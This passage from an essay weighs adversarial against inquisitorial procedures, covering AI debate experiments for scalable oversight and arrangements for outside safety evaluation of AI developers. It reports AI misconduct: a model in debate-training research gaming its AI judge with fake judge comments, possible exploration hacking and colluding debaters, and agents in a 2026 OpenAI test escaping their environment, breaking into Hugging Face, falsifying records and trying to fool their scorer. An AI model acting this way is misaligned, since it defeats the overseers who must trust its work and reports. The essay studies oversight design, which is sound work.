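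Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) know of only four earlier experiments that compared the two systems directly, including the two by Block, Parker and their co-authors. All four took the disputes as given and left out trial costs, settlement and the effect of each system on how people behave before a dispute arises. A procedure that finds the truth more often might still do more harm overall if it is so expensive that injured people do not sue.

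People's preferences are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects invariably choose adversarial procedures, whatever legal system they are used to. They may value control over their own case. That is a reason to give them control, but it does not make the decisions more accurate.

### A whole country changes procedure

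Studying Uruguay's reform of criminal procedure avoids the artificiality of laboratory experiments. Until November 2017, a judge led the investigation and then decided the case, mostly from a written file. Under the new code, prosecutors investigate, both sides argue at public hearings, and the judge acts as a neutral referee. Cattaneo, Díaz and Titiunik (2025), in *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units*, measure the change in the number of crimes reported to the police in Montevideo, the capital, after the reform.

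The whole country switched on the same day, so there was no group of courts under the old rules for comparison. Cattaneo and colleagues compare reports in the city's 62 neighbourhoods from the days just before and just after the change, assuming that reports would otherwise have shown no trend over such a short time. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they calculate how often they would see one as large if the reform had no effect and the labels "before" and "after" were assigned at random. Reports rose by about 25 a day, or 8 percent, in the first week. Over the first year they were 33 percent higher than in the year before, but a comparison over so long a period could easily reflect other causes.

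The reform did more than move investigations from judges to prosecutors. The new code also introduced plea bargaining and alternatives to trial, and made detention before trial exceptional. Police officers had to learn new rules and work under prosecutors, some of whom had several hundred cases at once. The government also advertised the reform, including at bus stops. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as the effect of all these changes together.

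Even a precise estimate of the adversarial part would not show whether the courts convict the right people. Reports can rise because there is more crime or because victims are more willing to go to the police. The increase also appeared within a week, before the new procedure could have produced many verdicts. To measure accuracy, a researcher would need to know who was guilty in a sample of cases under each code, for instance from physical evidence that neither court had seen.

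## Experiments with AI systems arguing opposite sides

Accuracy is easier to measure when the advocates are AI systems, because researchers can pick questions whose answers they already know and run the same dispute many times. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems to answer honestly when people cannot check the answers themselves. Training rewards the winner, so over many debates the systems should learn to make claims that an equally able opponent cannot refute. The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

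### What each side sees and says

In the original proposal, the two systems choose their own answers and take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. One system's gain is the other's loss. If the question involves more material than the judge can read, each system may reveal small pieces of it. Irving and colleagues say these pieces must be genuine, because a debate about a coin toss is not useful if the coin stays hidden. In the first experiment, two systems argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge was a simple image-recognition program that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, the debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

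Most later experiments use a reading test. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them a different answer to defend. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were real. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to end the debate. Each extra round took a few points off the judge's score.

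Researchers compare debate with two other arrangements. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the system. In direct questioning, the judge answers alone, with or without the source material.

Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds. Comparing debate with direct questioning without the source shows whether hearing advocates helps the judge. A judge who has the source is like an inquisitorial decision maker who examines the evidence in person, so comparing debate with this condition shows how much the judge loses by relying on advocates.

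None of these comparisons includes a neutral investigator, such as an AI system told to report the evidence on both sides. Michael and colleagues explain that such a system would have to be trained to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is meant to solve. This is a good reason not to rely on a neutral AI investigator, but a researcher could still test one. The law students in the 1973 experiment reported almost perfectly when told to be neutral, and an AI system could easily be given the same instruction. Until someone runs that comparison, debate's successes against consultancy are little evidence of whether an adversarial procedure is better than an inquisitorial one.

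### The first results

Michael and colleagues mostly used human debaters, including 12 members of a university debating team, as stand-ins for more capable AI systems. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, judges' accuracy did not differ reliably between debate and consultancy.

GPT-4 was apparently so poor at misleading judges that they did not need an opposing debater. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 was also a weak debater, quoting only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters.

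*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters. The researchers used a newer version of GPT-4, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and then picked the most persuasive one. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in both studies.

| Study | Judges | Advocates | No advocate | One consultant | Two debaters |
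|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This suggests that rewarding systems for winning debates would also favour the truth, which is encouraging for debate as a training method. However, an AI judge that could read the story itself was right 92.5 percent of the time.

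Reading tests favour debate because the judge lacks information that the debaters can supply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and image interpretation, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Compared with asking the judge directly, debate clearly helped only on reading tasks, and even there every judge did better with the article than with a debate. On the tasks without a hidden text, debate helped one weaker judge (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to another, and made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate.

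### An adviser that chooses its own answer

Beating consultancy is fairly easy when the consultant is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can look artificially weak if the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 84 percent of the tasks that had no hidden text or images.

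Judges were about equally likely to believe a consultant whether it was right or wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of a consultant's right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 840 of them right, the judge accepts 756 right ones and 144 wrong ones. The accepted answers are still 84 percent right, so the judge's approval adds no information, and a system trained on it would learn to repeat its mistakes.

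With an opponent present, judges noticed wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 answers, 840 of them right, and accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 672 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 89 percent of the accepted answers are right. Yet if the judge has to choose between two answers every time, it is correct in only 752 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 772 for a judge who nearly always trusts the consultant. Debate can therefore be a better source of training rewards even when it produces fewer correct decisions.

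### Quotations as hard evidence

Verified quotations are hard evidence, because a debater can leave out a passage but cannot invent one. Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations affect the accuracy of AI judges. The judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments evidently helped the debater with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a debate more natural to follow with them.

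The reading tests nearly meet the conditions that Milgrom and Roberts set for competition to work, since both debaters have the whole story and opposite interests. With only a consultant, the judge has to know what to ask for. Michael and colleagues examined consultancies in which the judge reached the wrong answer, and in 52 percent of them the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges saw less of the story in debates than in consultancies, 3.5 percent compared with 5.8 percent, but made fewer mistakes because the opponent picked the right passages.

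Without verified quotations, a debater can make up a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who has not read the story cannot tell. This is closer to Vaccari's model, except that lying takes almost no effort. The highlighting does not fully protect against this. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. These judges also preferred longer arguments and sometimes changed their decision when the two answers swapped places.

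### Disputed claims and newer experiments

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on the truth of claims about COVID-19, a subject on which, unlike science-fiction stories, people have opinions beforehand. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The AI advocates were given reference sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

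Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views. For the sceptics it was only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Debate improved the sceptics' accuracy from 62 to 69 percent, but a single consultant helped them too.

The results also depend heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time. Judges were right in about 84 percent of sessions when the consultant defended the truth, and in about 37 percent when it defended a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, one that was right about 70 percent of the time would leave them as accurate as a debate did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbots are in roughly the consultant's position, since a person usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. An opponent may therefore add little on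 easy questions. The case for having one is stronger when the adviser may be wrong, or has a reason to mislead, on the questions that matter.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) again finds that debate helps people but consultancy does not. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent, worse than guessing between two answers, to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028). Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. None of the methods of combining judgments significantly helped groups of AI judges of any size.

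The evidence on AI judges is mixed. People judged more accurately than AI systems in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges were as accurate as people, at 69.8 percent, and reached 78.5 percent when the researchers gave them human-like backgrounds and beliefs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) finds that a judge's success in debates over common misconceptions rises with its general ability. Kenton and colleagues suspect that AI systems are poor judges of debates partly because they are trained mostly to answer questions directly.

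The finding that human judges do better with debate than with consultancy has held up fairly well, except with the early GPT-4 debaters and possibly with judges who distrust the consensus. The evidence that debate is better than having no advocate is good when the debaters have information the judge lacks, and much weaker otherwise.

Assigning answers may also affect how well the advocates argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that on subjective questions, models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe. Yet an AI judge that compared the arguments side by side preferred those that went against the models' beliefs. These arguments cited more evidence and engaged more with the opponent. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore be a poor guide to debates where the systems choose their own.

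### Training with an opponent

Most of the experiments so far used people or existing language models as debaters, although the original aim was to train models by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests that kind of training. A model solved problems and was rewarded according to an AI judge's verdict on its solutions. Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The model had learned to fool the judge by using authoritative language, claiming that problems were flawed and inserting fake comments from the judge.

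When a second model argued against the solutions, accuracy on new problems took longer to reach its peak but stayed there. It rose more slowly partly because the researchers had to slow the learning to keep training with two models stable. This result is probably the most direct support for the original proposal, because the opponent removed the reward for persuasive mistakes during training. The comparison was with a single model that faced no critic, so it does not show how well a neutral critic would have done.

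### False arguments that nobody can pin down

Irving and colleagues hoped that debate could reduce a huge question to one small check. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also say how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names that half, and Alice then has to split it in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

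This works only if Bob can tell at each step which half is wrong. Michael and colleagues describe experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in which people debating counterintuitive physics problems often could not do this. A dishonest debater would give an obfuscated argument, a long argument with many parts in which neither debater could say with confidence which part contained the mistake, though both knew that the conclusion was false.

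Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The judge has time to check only one step, so Bob picks one at random and has a 1 percent chance of exposing the mistake. His failure to find a mistake is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge accepts any argument that survives the check, Alice wins 99 times out of 100, but if the judge rejects all arguments of this length, sound ones lose too.

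Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their reading tests, where a short quotation could often show which answer was right. Those tests are therefore poor evidence that debate will work on long chains of reasoning.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process for that claim. Both receive rewards in every round.

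In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 steps a 99 percent probability of being true. Alice does not know which step is false either, so she cannot reliably pick a step where Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she claims. If the judge combines the estimates as though the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 37 percent. Alice's argument then no longer establishes her conclusion, even though nobody has found the mistake.

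The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. In the older kind of debate, a dishonest debater could, with little computation, produce an argument that would take an impossible amount to refute.

The guarantee depends on the correct answer having a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change if the probability estimates are slightly wrong. A sound argument that needs all 100 of its independent steps to be true may not be stable, because estimating each step's probability at 99 percent instead of 100 lowers the conclusion's probability to 37 percent. If the conclusion needed only 60 of those steps to be true, the same small errors would hardly matter. Some correct answers may have no stable argument, and the protocol does not guarantee that an honest debater can win with those.

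The theorem also describes how debaters should play, but it leaves open whether training will teach them to do so. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists as a separate assumption that training will do this. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking.

### Opponents with the same blind spots

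Two copies of one model are equally skilled and have the same costs when searching for evidence, which is rarely true of two human litigants. Using them as opponents removes the bias that Daughety and Reinganum found when evidence costs one side more than the other, and neither copy can outspend the other.

But copies may also make the same mistakes. An opponent can expose a lie it recognizes, but neither copy will object to a falsehood that both believe. Suppose a model overlooks 20 percent of the flaws in an argument. If its opponent also overlooks 20 percent, and their oversights are independent, only 4 percent of the flaws will be missed by both. If the opponent overlooks exactly the same flaws, the figure remains 20 percent.

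Using a different model may not make the errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures this for AI judges, though not for debaters. Ten judges made such similar errors that their votes carried only about as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges. By the usual formula, ten judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to 10/(1+9r) independent ones, so a correlation of about 0.2 produces this loss. Differences in model family, prompt style or training did not eliminate the shared errors.

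The problem may grow as models improve. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. AI judges also give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. The judge and both debaters could then all accept the same error. The paper also summarizes an experiment in which discussion among different kinds of model helped, but debate among copies of one model did not. The different models held a round-table discussion, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about opponents competing to persuade a judge.

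Debaters from different developers might catch more mistakes than copies of one system, but they could also be unequal in skill, which using copies avoids. The debaters also might not really compete, although *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* assumes that they do. A zero-sum reward gives them nothing to share within the debate, but two systems might still cooperate if both wanted the judge to believe the same falsehood.

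Evidence from outside the models can correct mistakes they share. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rely on such evidence, for example simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. If both debaters wrongly believe that a program works, neither has a reason to say otherwise, but running it may show the judge that it fails.

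## Evidence about an AI system's safety

When a developer decides whether an AI system is safe enough to release, most of the evidence comes from tests that the developer chose, ran and paid for. Outsiders got a closer look in 2026, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

### Who searches, who pays and who decides

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, the tests they ran on it and the risks they found. The developer gathers the evidence, pays for it, presents it and decides whether to release the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release. It has nothing to sell, but it relies on developers for early access and cannot stop a release.

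METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic began with six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may redact some information, such as customer data. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and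 needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

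OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November 2026. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of groups but argues that the agreements give less than the employee-level access OpenAI had pledged.

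Governments are starting to use legal powers as well. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, fine the developer and order a model off the market. This is an inquisitorial procedure with legal force, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

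Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. If developers there choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do, the auditors will have the same reason to please their clients as the ones in Gujarat. Developers also release models too often for an annual audit to determine whether each one should be released.

| Arrangement | Who searches | Who pays | Who decides on release |
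|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Taxpayers | The developer |
| METR | METR's staff, with access from the developer | Donors | The developer |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Accenture's staff | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| European Commission | The Commission or experts it appoints | Mostly taxpayers | The developer, but the Commission can withdraw the model later |
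| Illinois audits from 2028 | An auditor | Probably the developer | The developer |

None of these arrangements pays anyone to argue against a release. The closest thing to an opposing party is California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit gives California a reason to search OpenAI's records for faults, but only after the harm has happened.

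### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test and was running the agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way.

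Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, after an internal alert led it to evidence that matched what Hugging Face had found. Hugging Face had a clue and OpenAI had the records, much like the correlated information in the experiments by Block and colleagues. But nobody had to force OpenAI to open its records.

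On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outsiders each published a report. The outsiders were two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of their work.

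| | OpenAI | The METR and Redwood team |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | May to late July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Records | Its own training runs, tests and security systems | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries supplied by OpenAI |
| People | Its own staff and advisers it engaged | Nine OpenAI researchers, whom the team interviewed |
| Missed warnings | Described | Outside the agreed questions |
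| Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | To find the solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it |

OpenAI gave the most damaging account of its own conduct in its technical report. According to the report, agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff shut the service down and made some changes, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

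Wijk and colleagues did not check any of this. Their agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI may have been candid because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and staying silent about the earlier warnings would have looked worse once someone else found them. A developer whose system caused a less visible problem would have less reason to be open.

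Outside investigators supplied some of the information missing from OpenAI's report. The report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues do not print the instructions either, but they report that the instructions allowed only the intended method and warned that any other would fail. They also found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

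The two reports give different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Hiding the answers better might stop an agent trying to steal them, but it would do little to stop one trying to deceive whoever checks its work.

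Some of the evidence was not hard, either, because agents had falsified records in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsified entries that the team noticed were small tests and easy to spot, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. The parties to a dispute lie in the models of Vaccari and of Emons and Fluet, whereas here the product under investigation had altered its own records, which could mislead the developer as easily as anyone else.

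The volume of records created another weakness. The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too much for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

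The investigators had expected to spend only two days at OpenAI, and they began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set, and they substantially revised their report each time. If the work had ended after two days, the independent report would have been based on a selection made by the company under investigation.

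### When a passed test justifies release

An example with invented numbers can show how good an outside check has to be. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system has a 0.5 probability of passing the developer's tests, and an unsafe one has a 0.2 probability. Releasing an unsafe system causes a loss of 10, and refusing a safe one causes a loss of 1.

Out of 1,000 systems, 250 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones pass, so a system that passes is two and a half times as likely to be safe as unsafe. But a wrong release does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, so releasing a system is justified only if the odds that it is safe are better than 10 to 1. Releasing every system that passes would therefore do more harm than releasing none.

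If an added reviewer never rejects a sound case and catches 75 of the 100 false passes, 250 safe and 25 unsafe systems remain, a ratio of exactly 10 to 1. Release makes sense only if the reviewer catches more than 75 percent of the false passes.

| Policy | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Release everything that passes | 100 | 250 | 1,250 |
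| Release if a reviewer who catches 60% finds no fault | 40 | 250 | 650 |
| Release if a reviewer who catches 75% finds no fault | 25 | 250 | 500 |
| Release if a reviewer who catches 90% finds no fault | 10 | 250 | 350 |

The required catch rate depends on how often unsafe systems pass the developer's tests. Some AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. If an unsafe system had a 0.4 chance of passing instead of 0.2, the reviewer would have to catch more than 87.5 percent of the false passes.

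A paid opponent and a neutral reviewer who each catch 90 percent of flaws are equally useful to the decision maker, so the choice depends on which of them can reach that rate. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate is the share of possible flaw locations they can see multiplied by the share of flaws they find there. A neutral evaluator inside the company might see 95 percent of the locations but find only 60 percent of the flaws in them, for a catch rate of 57 percent. An eager outside opponent might see only half of the locations but find 95 percent of the flaws in them, for a catch rate of about 48 percent. Reaching even 75 percent would require giving the evaluator a stronger reason to search or giving the opponent more access.

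### An independent evaluator

A neutral evaluator can contradict its host, as METR did at Anthropic. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it judged that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

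METR's researchers got no bonus for finding this. They may still search hard if they disagree with the developer, like the adviser in Che and Kartik's model. People who choose to work on AI risk may well think developers underestimate it. The neutral law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment also searched hard, though only for a single session.

The more serious worry is that the evaluator depends on the developer. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even an unpaid evaluator may fear that if it offends the developer, the next invitation will go to someone more lenient.

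Access to a company's staff can be fragile too. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe it dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, and one of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

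Evaluators can partly address the developer's control over evidence by disclosing it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Apollo Research secured a similar right at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can be suspicious of missing evidence only if the evaluator is free to tell them about it.

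The other part is to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A levy on AI developers could fund a central pool that assigns and pays evaluators, as in the Gujarat reform that Duflo and colleagues tested. The evaluators would also need a legal right of entry like the Commission's, because an independent evaluator is of little use if the developer can refuse it access. The pool would need enough evaluators to choose from, and there may be too few at present, since METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

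### A funded opponent

A developer can set out its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A funded opponent would look for the weakest step in the argument and urge a decision maker outside the company to refuse approval. The opponent's reward would depend on the decision, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, so the opponent would have a reason to keep looking for flaws when an evaluator might be satisfied.

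Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, which is fairly close to an adversarial procedure. But these evaluators would have no stake in whether the claims hold up.

Criminal courts offer a precedent for the more partisan version. American prosecutors use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample from a crime scene points to the defendant. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Abebe, Hardt and colleagues observe that the head of the company behind one such program, TrueAllele, had co-authored seven of the eight validation studies on a published list. The eighth includes thanks to him and two of his employees for their guidance. In a prominent 2016 case, two leading programs led to different conclusions about the same sample.

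Abebe and colleagues propose that the defence test software used to produce evidence against a defendant. Defence lawyers would choose the kind of sample most relevant to their client and the type of error to measure, such as wrongly linking an innocent person to a crime. Abebe and colleagues argue that reading the source code is not enough, since it may reveal programming mistakes without showing how often the program is wrong.

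Suppose a vendor tests a program on 1,000 samples and finds 12 false matches, 2 among 950 simple samples and 10 among 50 complicated ones. The vendor can truthfully report an error rate of 1.2 percent, although the rate for complicated samples is 20 percent. A neutral tester might report only the average, but a lawyer whose client's case involves a complicated sample has good reason to ask how the program performed on those samples.

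An opponent of an AI system's release could do the same with the uses he considers most dangerous. He could also run hundreds of tests and present only the worst result, the kind of selection that Daughety and Reinganum study. Such selection is easier to correct for with AI systems than in court, because the tests run on computers that can record every attempt by either side. The decision maker could ask how many tests each side ran, provided that neither side controls the record.

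An opponent who gains from any refusal will attack sound cases too. In the illustration, if he defeats 20 percent of them, he has to catch more than 80 percent of the false passes to make release worthwhile, instead of 75 percent. The developer therefore needs a chance to answer, and Fluet and Lanzi's results on cross-examination support this. A system that fails the developer's tests would stay unreleased anyway, so nobody needs to pay an opponent for the 650 systems in 1,000 that fail. Beniers and colleagues would order a yes-or-no decision this way.

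Developers would probably object to showing their secrets to someone whose job is to defeat them. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has made a similar argument about publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risk.

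Developers have good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but less reason to keep it from an opponent who works on their premises under a duty of confidence and presents his case in a closed hearing. He is rewarded for persuading the decision maker, so he gains nothing by publishing. OpenAI has already arranged a secure on-site environment for its outside assessors. A larger obstacle is that developers still make the release decision themselves, so an opponent can do little, because the only party he can persuade is the one he is arguing against.

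### Bounties for flaws

A regulator could pay for each serious flaw that someone finds, instead of paying for a refusal. Tirole's argument implies that this removes the cost advantage of opposed advocates, as long as someone can define a flaw in advance. Some flaws are easy to define. For example, an agent that reaches the internet from a sealed test environment has plainly done something it should not, and other people can try to reproduce the result. A claim that the developer's tests measure the wrong thing is much harder to define in advance.

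The rarer flaws are, the larger the bounty has to be. In the illustration, 100 of the 350 systems that pass are unsafe. If a search costs $100,000 and catches 80 percent of the unsafe ones, it succeeds about 23 percent of the time, so the bounty has to be at least $437,500 to cover its cost. If only one passing system in 20 were unsafe, the bounty would have to be $2.5 million. The average payment per search is $100,000 in both cases, but few people can afford to pay for 25 searches before one succeeds.

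An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the system is sound or that nobody thought the search was worth the effort. As in Kim's model of expert witnesses, the lack of a claim is informative only if the regulator believes that somebody searched. A regulator could learn more by paying a few teams a basic fee to search and record what they do, with a bounty in addition to the fee.

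For AI systems, the bounty might also reward dangerous knowledge. If the flaw is that a model will help someone make a weapon, a public bounty encourages strangers to find out how. The regulator can reduce this danger by limiting the work to vetted people who report privately, and by letting them prove the flaw on harmless substitutes. Security researchers already report flaws privately so that the maker can fix them before outsiders learn the details. In July 2026, OpenAI privately told a software supplier about a weakness that OpenAI's own agents had exploited.

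Restricting access leaves fewer people to search, and bounties are also limited because outsiders can usually test only a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's own staff were best placed to notice it, and around 26 May one internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the incident-response leaders still did not understand why the messages mattered. A bounty open to employees, with protection against dismissal, might bring such observations to a regulator sooner.

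### An evaluator whose file both sides may contest

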